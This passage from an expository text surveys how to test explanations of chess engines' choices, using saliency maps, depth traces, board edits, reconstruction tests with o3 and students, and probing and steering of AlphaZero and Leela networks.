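Let Δp be the fall in the chosen move's share when the piece is removed. A second number, K, starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the removal changes the relative scores of the other moves. The piece's saliency is

2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

With scores in pawns, A's share in the two-move tree is 0.71. If removing a piece lowers both moves' scores by three pawns, the share stays at 0.71 and the piece's saliency is zero. If removing it lowers only A's score, by 1.2 pawns, the share falls to 0.43, so Δp is about 0.29. There is only one other move, so K stays at 1 and the saliency is 0.44.

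To check the maps, Puri and colleagues took 100 puzzles with a single correct move and asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered. Given a random marked piece and a random unmarked one, the method ranked the marked piece higher about 92 per cent of the time. This figure stayed the same when the researchers removed a random piece that the three players had considered unimportant. In another test, forty club players solved 72 per cent of puzzles with these maps and 57 per cent without maps. With two older kinds of map, they solved 41 and 25 per cent.

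This is good evidence that the maps pick out pieces that matter to the solution, but weaker evidence about Stockfish's choice, because the experts were judging the chess. The formula also has a bias that matters for contrastive explanations, because K lowers the score of a piece whose removal improves one of the rejected moves. Puri and colleagues intend this, and they give the example of a black pawn on c6 whose removal makes the bishop's move to b4 more attractive. But if someone asks why the engine played the bishop to b6 rather than b4, that pawn may be the reason. In a tree with more moves, the method would similarly lower the score of a piece that refutes B, even though the refutation decided the choice.

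For checkmates, the rules of chess can be used instead of expert judgment to identify the pieces that matter. In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) counted a piece as essential if removing it ends the mate. They trained a neural network to recognize checkmate with about 99 per cent accuracy and applied several common attribution methods to it. In one mate, all four methods they illustrated highlighted the king and the attacking queen but gave little weight to two pawns that were also essential. The attribution maps alone don't show whether the network had learned to rely on a queen near the king or the methods missed its use of the pawns.

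Atrey and colleagues tested a saliency map by changing the game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the wall that lets the ball reach the top, which seemed to support the popular idea that the program aims for the gap. If it does, the highlighting should follow the gap when the wall moves sideways. But the highlighting weakened when they moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right. They recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them, which is sensible advice for chess too.

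### Find the depth at which the choice changes

A checker can also keep the position fixed and change how deep the engine searches. Chess engines normally search to a shallow depth first and then repeat the search one ply deeper each time. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that engines do this to have a move ready whenever time runs out and to use the shallow searches to order moves in the deeper ones. Repeating the search also gives the engine a preferred move at every depth.

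Suppose that after one ply the engine scores A at +0.7 and B, which wins a pawn, at +1.0. After two plies the scores are +0.6 and −0.3. The engine switches to A because B's score has fallen by 1.3, while A's has fallen by only 0.1. White's extra space was already on the board after one ply, so if it had been enough to decide the choice, A should have led from the start. Similarly, Deep Blue switched to 37.Be4 when the queen move's score fell.

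A useful trace includes the scores and main lines of both moves as well as the depth at which the engine switches between them. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) offers a model. It stores the scores of the engine's top four moves at depths 12, 16, 20, 25 and 28 and measures how much the position's evaluation varies across those depths. For a single move, the checker can record the scores and main lines at every depth and find the depth from which A stays ahead of B. If B's main line changes there, the new moves are the first place to look for a reason. With Monte Carlo tree search, the checker can increase the number of visits instead of the depth.

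Switches between depths are common. *Matilda* (2026) compared an engine's rankings at depths 14 and 21 in about 90,000 cases from the games of very strong players, and found that the best candidate was the same in only 67.8 per cent. Shallow scores can also be badly wrong. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) looked at a form of chess with shuffled starting positions and found that the large advantages an engine reported at depth 10 disappeared in deeper searches. An explanation based on a lead that exists at only one depth is therefore suspect.

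The depth at which an engine switches moves also doesn't show how many moves ahead the reason lies. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that an engine's rules of thumb can make it wrongly skip a line until a deeper search. A switch at depth 18 could therefore come from a reply six plies away that the engine had been skipping until then.

### Unnatural positions and edits that change too much

Changing the search has the advantage of leaving the position intact. Removing pieces can produce boards that no game would reach, and a network trained on ordinary games may score them inaccurately. In the tests on Leela, rotating or reflecting artificial boards without pawns changed the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases. This is a reason for caution about scores on artificial boards, although the figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.4 per cent for swapping sides because it uses the largest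 difference among several versions of each board.

Some edited boards are illegal. When Stockfish rejects one, Spinnato's program gives the turn to the other player, and if that fails, it enters a 50 per cent chance of winning. This lets the calculation finish, but some of the numbers in the average no longer describe the effect of a missing piece. Whoever runs the test should count how often this happens and check whether the result holds without those boards. Small changes to a position from a real game are safer, and an edit that a few different earlier moves could have produced is better still.

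A legal edit can also change several things at once, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. In Spinnato's example, the rook on e4 stands between the black queen and the white king, so removing it leaves White a rook down and in check. The drop of 21.7 points combines the two effects.

Even an edit that looks neutral can change which moves are allowed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) mirrored chess positions from left to right, which keeps the rules the same only if neither side can still castle. In 349 of its 500 pairs, at least one side could castle in the original but not in the mirrored version.

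Comparing the legal moves, checks, pins and castling rights before and after an edit will reveal many of these side effects. The checker can also test the same reason in two ways, by moving the knight away or by adding a pawn that guards its central square. Both edits keep the knight out of the centre, but they have different side effects. If the engine takes the original pawn after both edits and declines it after the controls, that is much stronger evidence that the knight was the cause than the result of either edit alone.

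### Two reasons that hide each other

When two reasons are each enough for a choice, removing only one doesn't change the choice. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a car that reads a direction and a distance from a road sign. It turns right if it sees either the word "right" or a distance of 10 miles, and guesses if it sees neither. When the sign shows both, hiding one still leaves a 100 per cent chance of turning right, so testing each item separately would make both seem irrelevant. Hiding both lowers the chance to 50 per cent. The Shapley calculation includes this case and splits the 50-point drop equally, giving each item 25 points.

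This happened with the knight explanation. Removing the 0.60 penalty for the knight raised B only to +0.3, and removing the 0.40 mobility penalty alone would raise it only to +0.1, both below A's +0.6. Removing both penalties raises B to +0.7, and the engine takes the pawn. The knight was therefore one of the reasons the engine declined the pawn, but saying it declined "because of the knight" is too strong.

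The same thing can happen with whole refutations. If Black's third reply to B scored −0.2 instead of +1.1, removing the second reply would leave B at −0.2, and the engine would still play A. Mücke and Pfahler's definition of an essential piece has the same weakness. If two pieces guard the same escape square, removing either one still leaves mate, so guarding that square doesn't make either piece essential.

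If the engine scores a move well above the alternatives but no single edit changes its choice, several reasons may each be enough to support the move. The checker should then remove the stated reasons in pairs. Five reasons make only ten pairs, which is manageable for one move. If removing one reason doesn't change the choice, that should count against the claim that this reason decided the choice on its own, but the reason may still have played a part.

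## Give the explanation to a player and see whether they can follow the engine

Editing a position works well for testing a single reason, such as one involving the black knight. But annotators also write plans, which tell a player what to do after each likely reply. We can test a plan by giving it to a player. If the plan preserves the engine's moves, the player should find them more often with it than without it, including after replies outside the main line. This is a reconstruction test, because the player has to rebuild the engine's moves from words.

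Researchers use a similar test for language models, asking whether a reader can predict a model's answers from its explanations. Chess researchers rarely test explanations. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026. Only six measured whether explanations were correct or useful, and only five measured whether they were faithful.

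### Turn the search tree into a plan

Cui and colleagues ran the reconstruction test on 100 Lichess puzzles, each with a fixed length in plies. A plan that covered every possible reply would soon be too long to use, so they included only the engine's best move on each of the solver's turns and its three highest-ranked replies on each of the opponent's turns. For a three-ply puzzle, the plan contains one first move, three replies and an answer to each.

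A language model then turned this pruned tree into a short description for another player. In one puzzle, a white rook on d6 gives check to the black king. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, wrote that Black should take the rook with the king, and then gave Black's replies to a queen capture, a bishop capture and a knight check.

### Play on against the reply the player handles worst

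A player can do well against the best replies and still have a bad strategy. Cui and colleagues give an example from noughts and crosses in which the second player wins if possible, otherwise blocks, and otherwise takes the centre, a corner or a side, in that order. This strategy draws against an opponent who starts in the centre but can lose to one who starts in a corner.

To find such weaknesses, they let the player make a first move and then had the engine pick three strong replies. The player answered each one, and Stockfish 16 estimated the player's winning chance in each resulting position on a scale from 0 to 1. Play continued only from the position with the lowest chance, so if the chances were 0.84, 0.79 and 0.41, it continued from the third. They repeated this until the puzzle ended and recorded the winning chance in the final position.

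If the player has m moves to make, this procedure asks for

1 + 3(m − 1)

moves, whereas following every branch would take (3^m − 1)/2. For five moves, that is 13 instead of 121. The saving has a cost, because the branch that stood at 0.79 might have gone badly wrong two moves later. The player's true worst result may therefore be lower than the recorded score.

"Outside the main line" also has a narrow meaning here. The test used the engine's top three replies, and so did the tree behind the description. As long as the player follows the plan, its writer had normally seen the opponent's replies. The test therefore provides little evidence about what the player would do after a reply that the plan doesn't cover.

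### What helped o3

Cui and colleagues used two language models as players, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b. The share of the possible gain is

(score with help − score without help) / (engine's score − score without help)

| What the player received | o3's score | Share of possible gain | gpt-oss-120b's score | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0% | 0.195 | 0% |
| Concept keywords | 0.611 | −4% | 0.320 | 18% |
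| o3's description, from the keywords | 0.648 | 10% | 0.475 | 41% |
| o3's description, from the tree | 0.813 | 75% | 0.580 | 56% |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 90% | 0.602 | 60% |
| The engine's own moves | 0.877 | 100% | 0.877 | 100% |

The description gave o3 three quarters of the possible gain, so it kept most of the information o3 needed. The tree did slightly better. When o3 also criticized and revised its description for up to three rounds while looking at the tree, its score as a player rose to 0.851, the same as with the tree.

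Revision can also make a description worse. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the descriptions, revising them lowered o3's score from 0.795 to 0.678. In the puzzle with the rook on d6, the revised text gave the correct first move but described Black's position as essentially lost, although the solution leaves Black well ahead. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports that an explanation of a simple two-player game also harmed people's understanding when it required too much searching and offered no shortcuts.

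### Strategic words without moves

The keywords were themes that Lichess players had voted on for each puzzle, so they were probably accurate. They still didn't help o3, whose score fell by 0.011, well within the variation between runs. Letting o3 reconsider its moves, without any strategic information, raised its score to 0.698.

A likely reason is that o3 could already interpret the words but needed to be shown which move they referred to. When o3 and gpt-oss-120b had to write a description from the keywords alone, both got the puzzle with the rook on d6 wrong. They recommended that Black capture with the queen on b5 or b7, but the only legal capture was the king taking the rook.

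The keywords helped gpt-oss-120b, and o3's description of them helped it more. Cui and colleagues attribute part of that larger gain to concrete moves that o3 added, so a reader could easily credit the strategic vocabulary for an improvement that came from the moves.

Several moves in the same position may improve king safety, so the phrase alone doesn't tell a player which one to choose. The keywords could still have been true and faithful.

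### Thirty students and thirty puzzles

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on 30 puzzles from Chandler's *Chess Tactics for Kids* (2003). Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description that o3 had written from the engine's tree. Three groups of students received the puzzles in different combinations, so that every puzzle appeared in all three conditions.

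The students answered every position they could reach by playing the engine's moves. If a student chose a different move in the branch being followed, scoring stopped there, because the researchers couldn't ask for more moves afterwards. They applied the same rule to o3 for comparison. The engine scored 0.722 on these puzzles.

| Player and replies tested | No help | Human-written | Share of possible gain | Model-written | Share of possible gain |
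|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 33% | 0.513 | 27% |
| Students, main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 45% | 0.604 | 56% |
| o3, three replies | 0.387 | 0.588 | 60% | 0.619 | 69% |
| o3, main line only | 0.480 | 0.646 | 69% | 0.722 | 100% |

Both kinds of description helped the students, but it is uncertain which helped more. The averages for the two kinds differ by 0.018 with three replies and by 0.031 on the main line. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across students, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 0.03, ignoring that the same students took part in every condition, so either difference could easily be due to chance.

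The two rows show that testing three replies lowered the students' score by 0.042 with the book's solutions and by 0.091 with o3's descriptions. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3's descriptions captured the main line well but the other variations less well. This is surprising, because o3 was given the side variations and often listed them, whereas the book's solutions are much shorter.

One puzzle suggests a possible reason. According to the book, White can give up the queen on d5 because a knight fork on c7 wins it back. The model's description includes the fork but lists other replies around it, and it calls the black knight on d5 a pawn. Understanding the fork may let a student work out what to do after another reply, without having to find the right entry in a list and trust it. Trusting the list is harder after noticing a mistake, and one participant did point out errors like the misnamed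 knight.

### The player is part of the measurement

Two players can get different results from the same description, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. They sensibly treat their scores as measuring how well a description works for a given class of players. The clearest evidence that the player matters is that gpt-oss-120b achieved only 60 per cent of the possible gain when given the tree. A better explanation would hardly have helped, because the tree already contained the engine's answer to each of the replies tested.

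One way to allow for this is to compare the description with the tree instead of with perfect play. By that measure, o3's description gave gpt-oss-120b 95 per cent of the gain it got from the tree, and gave o3 itself 83 per cent. The description looks worse for gpt-oss-120b in the earlier table mainly because gpt-oss-120b is worse at using help of any kind.

Players who score about the same without help can gain different amounts from an explanation. When tested on three replies, students rated 800 or less scored 0.396 without help and o3 scored 0.387. With the model-written descriptions, the students scored 0.453 and o3 scored 0.619. A language model may be better at following a dense list of variations, so it is a poor substitute for a student when the aim is to find out what students can use.

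In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found a related effect in simulations. They summarized a program's behaviour with examples of its actions and had other programs reconstruct the rest. Some of these programs copied actions from similar situations, while others inferred the first program's goals. Reconstruction was usually best when the summary had been designed for the method the reconstructing program used.

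Stronger players cause a different problem, because a description probably has less room to help them and they could repair a faulty plan without anyone noticing. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate chess ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and say that current models have improved greatly on their predecessors. Players like these would probably start well above o3's 0.622.

Cui and colleagues suggest that even o3 used the tree as a hint and relied on its own ability for the rest, rather than following the plan literally. They repeated the test on 50 positions from xiangqi, or Chinese chess, which o3 plays badly. It scored 0.083 without the tree and 0.453 with it, while the engine scored 0.651. If o3 had simply looked up each move, it should have come close to the engine, as it did in chess.

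### The right moves for the wrong reason

In the puzzle with the rook on d6, o3's description says that Black's king captures a knight there. The piece is a rook, but a player who follows the description still makes the engine's move. The test gives full credit for that move despite the false statement.

The book's solutions helped students find Stockfish 16's moves. Chandler published the solutions in 2003, long before the engine existed, so they can't be based on anything that happened inside it. A plan can help students find an engine's move because its author understood the chess, however the engine chose the move.

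A player can score well without choosing the engine's moves, since another move that leads to an equally good position counts just as much. Lage and colleagues measured separately how often the reconstructed actions matched the original program's and how much value the reconstruction lost. A checker can do the same in chess by reporting the share of matching moves along with the winning chance.

A larger problem is that most of these descriptions name the moves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes an extreme case from tests in which language models predict a classifier's output. When the researchers hid the real class names, an "explanation" that only named the predicted class outscored every real method they tested.

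*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) tries to correct for this. It first checks whether a reader can get the answer from the explanation alone. It then measures the gain separately for explanations that reveal the answer and those that don't, and averages the two. This would be hard to apply to chess plans, because a plan is meant to name moves, so nearly all of them would reveal the answer.

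To test the reasons, a checker can instead keep the moves and replace the reasons with false ones. If the player scores just as well, the original score was no evidence for the reasons. The checker can also usefully remove the moves and try the reasons on new positions where the same idea should work. Cui and colleagues' puzzles aren't well suited to this, because they are short and tactical, chosen so that good and bad moves lead to very different results. If a reason is that White gains space, the extra space may take twenty moves to matter, long after such a puzzle has ended.

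### Take the explanation away before the test

Another way to stop players from copying moves is to let them practise with explanations and then test them without any. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) uses this design for models that learn from other models. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) used it with 60 people who played chess endgames over three days. One group practised without guidance, and another saw the best move highlighted. A third group also read reasons taken from Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation terms, such as mobility and passed pawns. The fourth group's reasons also included captures, checks and checkmates.

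In games without help, the third group did not do significantly better than either of the first two. The fourth won significantly more than each of the first two, but not significantly more than the third. The highlighted moves are a useful control because they separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of seeing the answer. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue for a further control in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, an empty explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous". They expect almost any explanation to please users more than none, so satisfaction is weak evidence of quality.

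Das and Chernova correctly describe the added reasons as knowledge from outside the engine's evaluation function, but the engine may still have chosen its moves for those reasons. Every endgame could be won in fewer than five moves, so Stockfish's search would normally have found the checkmate and chosen the move because of it, with mobility and passed pawns playing little part. Telling players about a coming checkmate was therefore probably more faithful, as well as more useful, than citing factors from the evaluation function.

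## Look inside the network for the stated concept

Das and Chernova could read terms such as mobility and passed pawns directly from Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation. A neural network has no such named terms, so an annotator who says that it chose a move for king safety is making a claim about thousands of unlabelled numbers inside it. Researchers test such claims by looking for the concept in those numbers, then changing the numbers to see whether the move changes.

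### How a probe works

A neural network processes a position in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and passes them on. In AlphaZero's chess network, each of the 20 layers produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. The last layer feeds two outputs, the move probabilities and the value of the position.

A probe is a simple model trained to read a concept from these activations. To build one for king safety, a researcher takes a large set of positions and gives each a king-safety score, for example from an old version of Stockfish. The researcher then runs the positions through the network, records the activations z of one layer, and looks for weights that turn them into the score:

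estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The best weights are those that make this sum as small as possible:

average of (true score − estimate)² + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

The second part pushes most weights to zero, which keeps the probe simple. A more flexible probe might compute king safety from the placement of the pieces, so its success would reveal little about the network.

The researcher scores the probe on new positions with

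r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average score)

Suppose the true scores in four positions are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the probe estimates 15, 20, 25 and 40. Its squared errors add up to 50. Always answering 25, the average, would give 500, so r² is 1 − 50/500 = 0.9. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual measure is accuracy, and a probe should do clearly better than guessing.

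A high score can still be misleading, so researchers repeat the test under conditions where it should fail.

| Control | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Train the probe on the network's input | The concept is easy to read from the board, and the network adds nothing |
| Train it to predict random numbers | The probe has so many activations to choose from that it can fit anything |
| Train it on an untrained network | The concept is readable without any learning |
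| Train it on scrambled boards | The probe relies on clues that have nothing to do with the game |

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021; journal version 2022), trained probes on every layer of AlphaZero's network at many points in its training. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they looked for the components of Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation and 116 narrower features, such as forks and pins. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000.

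Probes found many of the concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without any human games. From step 64,000 of a million training steps onward, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75. Accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. One probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead without any search.

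McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all twelve where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't have to account for such captures because the engine's quiescence search resolves them first, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for them itself.

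Other concepts, especially those about pawns, were hard or impossible to read. The network may still represent them, because a probe with few non-zero weights does badly on information spread over many squares. Probe accuracy for threats and for material imbalance peaked in the early layers and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either use this information and discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

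Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar decline in another strong chess network. Accuracy for concepts such as control of the centre and knight outposts reached 85 per cent in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". The AlphaZero study's more modest explanation fits these percentages just as well. A layer close to the output has to represent which move to play, and may no longer need a separate record of the outpost that led to that move.

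### Why finding king safety doesn't show that the network used it

Suppose one activation stands for mobility and another for king safety, and the next layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0. A probe would read king safety perfectly, but the network would play the same moves if the king safety activation were removed.

The probe may also be detecting something other than the stated concept. Kings tend to be safer when the queens are off the board, so a probe could predict king safety fairly well by detecting queens. Testing it on new positions won't reveal this if the same correlation holds there. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

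The researchers took one step towards measuring whether the network uses these concepts, by predicting its value output from six of Stockfish's concepts. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps. This links king safety to the network's output, which a probe alone doesn't do, but the link is still a correlation. King safety would also get a positive weight if the network valued a feature that usually accompanies a safe king.

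The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these numbers. He thought that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps was in understanding king safety in imbalanced positions. His opinion is useful independent evidence of how AlphaZero's play changed, but it can't show which activations caused the change. AlphaZero also used search in those games, so he wasn't judging the network alone.

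Even real use of king safety doesn't explain a choice between two moves that leave the king equally safe.

### Tests of use in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain. A basic concept is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of those cells, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other.

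Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-style program on a 9 × 9 board. For each concept they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, so that each board held the same information but no longer made sense as a Hex position. They counted only the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real boards and its accuracy on the rearranged ones. Probes found most of the concepts by this measure, though patterns along the edge of the board were so easy to detect that the difference was small.

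To test whether the program could use each concept, they built 100 boards per concept in which the opponent attacks the pattern and the program loses unless it gives the right reply. By the end of training, it could use all the helpful patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them. In about a quarter of those tests, it still wasted a move on one, perhaps because a wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already won.

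These tests come closer to showing that the program uses the concept, but a program could pass them by following a cruder rule. On every board, the opponent was about to complete a winning chain, so "block the chain" might be enough. Lovering and colleagues mention this possibility. They didn't check whether the program failed to use a bridge on the same boards where its network failed to represent one.

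Across 21 stages of training, the program began to pass the playing tests before the probes began to improve. The search seems to have found the winning replies first, and the network learned the concept later as it learned to imitate the search. Early in training, an annotator could therefore correctly say that the program had completed a bridge, even though the probes could not yet read that concept from its network.

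### Change the activations

To show that the network uses the concept, a researcher has to change the part of the network that seems to hold it and see what happens to the move. Ablation sets some activations to zero, patching replaces them with activations from another position, and steering pushes them in the direction associated with more or less of the concept.

Editing the board to change one thing often changes others too. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned against its king. A researcher can't make the queen safe from capture without also changing whether the king would be in check. These interventions inside the network at least let a researcher try to change one without the other.

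They also warn that such a change may produce activations that never occur in normal play, which may make the network's output nonsense. As with edits to the board, the researcher needs a control of the same size, such as a push in a random direction. If king safety explains the move, weakening that concept should make the network switch to the riskier alternative, while a random push, or one along an unrelated concept, should not. Testing the changed network on ordinary positions would show whether it still plays sensibly.

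### Look-ahead inside Leela

The strongest evidence of this kind concerns future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of Leela that outputs move probabilities, with search switched off. This network still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

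In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. An annotator would say that the sacrifice works because of the rook's next move. If that is also why the network chooses the knight move, information about h4 should matter before either side has moved.

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They intended this to isolate whatever Leela computes beyond simple pattern recognition. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and patched in activations from the altered position, one square at a time.

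Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged 0.55.

They also found a route the information takes. Transformers pass information between squares through attention, a set of numbers that determine how much each square draws on every other. One attention unit in a late layer often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A single number, out of about 1.5 million in the network, controls that transfer, and setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the unit's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller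 effect.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move. It predicted the correct destination square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. This result alone would show only that the information is present in the network. Together with the patching and ablation results, it is good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the current one.

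The evidence covers a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that had a single best line and that Leela had solved. Sacrifices were common, and in 83 per cent of the puzzles the reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually a capture, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. The results were weaker in the other puzzles. The study also didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since reported evidence that it considers more than one sequence and processes information up to seven moves ahead. The extent of this look-ahead varies greatly with the position, so a general finding that Leela looks ahead doesn't establish that it did so for a given move.

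### When the network finds the right move and drops it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show another way that looking inside the network can mislead. They studied the same network and read off the move it would choose if its later layers were skipped. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with a worse one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

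The look-ahead was still working. Probes could predict the third move in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. Cutting the attention number that Jenner and colleagues had identified still made the correct move less likely. In one mate-in-two puzzle, its probability fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The network chose a wrong move both before and after the cut, so look-ahead influenced the probabilities without determining the choice. Tests of an explanation should therefore check whether the preferred move changes, as well as whether the probabilities do.

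Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the final layers favour safety. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaced it with a quiet move. To measure this preference, they calculated how much each legal move m changes a concept c and weighted the changes by the move probabilities π at a given layer:

preference = Σ π(m) · (c after m − c before m)

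Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 centipawns and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice a probability of 30 per cent and the quiet move 70 per cent has a preference of −5, and one that gives them 10 and 90 per cent has a preference of +5. In Leela, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered the network against these preferences. The best single setting reduced its response to the opponent's threats in layer 13. This raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, and recovered 71.7 per cent of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Steering by the same amount in 50 random directions helped much less, so the improvement didn't come just from disturbing the network.

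This is better evidence for "the network played it safe" than a probe could provide, but it doesn't isolate one concept. Steering against king safety helped too, as did steering along several concepts less directly related to safety. With the best setting, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that it hadn't solved at any layer. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because so many of them involve sacrifices. The intervention was also large, half the size of the layer's average activations, and it made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

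The forgotten puzzles show that evidence from inside the network may not confirm an annotator's explanation. A researcher could find the winning combination there, show that it affects the output, and still be wrong to cite it as the reason for the move.

### Concepts that people had no name for

All these studies begin with something people can already describe. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might lack. PNAS published a version of the study in 2025.

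They used AlphaZero's search to find contrasts. From one position, the search produces a strong line and several weaker ones. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates them at each step:

v · z(strong line) ≥ v · z(weak line)

Among the directions that met this condition, they preferred ones that used few activations. Such a direction is a candidate concept, but it has no name and may reflect an accident of the chosen lines.

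The researchers used two filters to narrow the list of concepts. To test teachability, they trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new, similar positions. To test novelty, they compared activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from human games, and kept directions that the AlphaZero activations could reconstruct better than the human ones. The novelty test measures how unusual a concept is in recorded human play, but a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely occurs in games. The researchers also tested whether the network uses a concept by amplifying it inside the network and observing the effect on its moves.

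Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied positions with AlphaZero's moves and lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. Their score was the share of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | +42 |
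| 2 | 33% | 58% | +25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | +17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | +6 |

The players described some of the ideas as clever and others as unnatural. They found the positions complicated even when they could see AlphaZero's solutions.

The percentages fit scores out of 12 for the first three players and out of 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and the four players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved about one time in sixteen. The result is encouraging for such a small study, but it doesn't show what the players learned.

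The study had no control group, so the improvement could have come from practice or an easier final set. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as that the answer in these puzzles is often a move they would normally reject. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help separate these possibilities. If that group improved just as much, the particular concepts would explain little of the improvement.

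Schut and colleagues can reasonably claim that very strong players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its moves. It is harder to say whether the players learned the concept that the direction represents, because they might have found a different idea that leads to the same moves, just as Chandler's solutions helped students find Stockfish's moves.

### What the search adds

McGrath and colleagues left the search out of their study, and Jenner and colleagues switched it off. In a real game, AlphaZero and Leela search by running the network on many positions, then play the move with the most visits. A finding about the network's activations in the current position therefore concerns only one of the inputs to that choice.

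Under the selection rule for Monte Carlo tree search, the final move can differ from the network's first preference. Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 80 per cent and a sacrifice 5 per cent. The quiet move's average value stays at 0.10, an unvisited move counts as 0, and the exploration constant c is 1. The sacrifice gets its first visit after about 26 visits to the quiet move. If the positions after the sacrifice are worth 0.90, nearly all further visits go to it, and the engine eventually plays it. If the network had given the sacrifice a probability of 1 per cent, its first visit would have come only after about 230 visits to the quiet move.

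Sandmann and colleagues observed the same effect in the forgotten puzzles. When they ran the search from Leela's training procedure, the correct move got the most visits in 99.4 per cent of them. This is partly because the network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the network's preferred move in 97.0 per cent of cases. When the search was smaller, the final layer's preference for safety made the solution harder to find. "The network preferred safety" is therefore a fair account of the network's first guess in these puzzles, but it is false for the move the full engine plays once it has searched enough.

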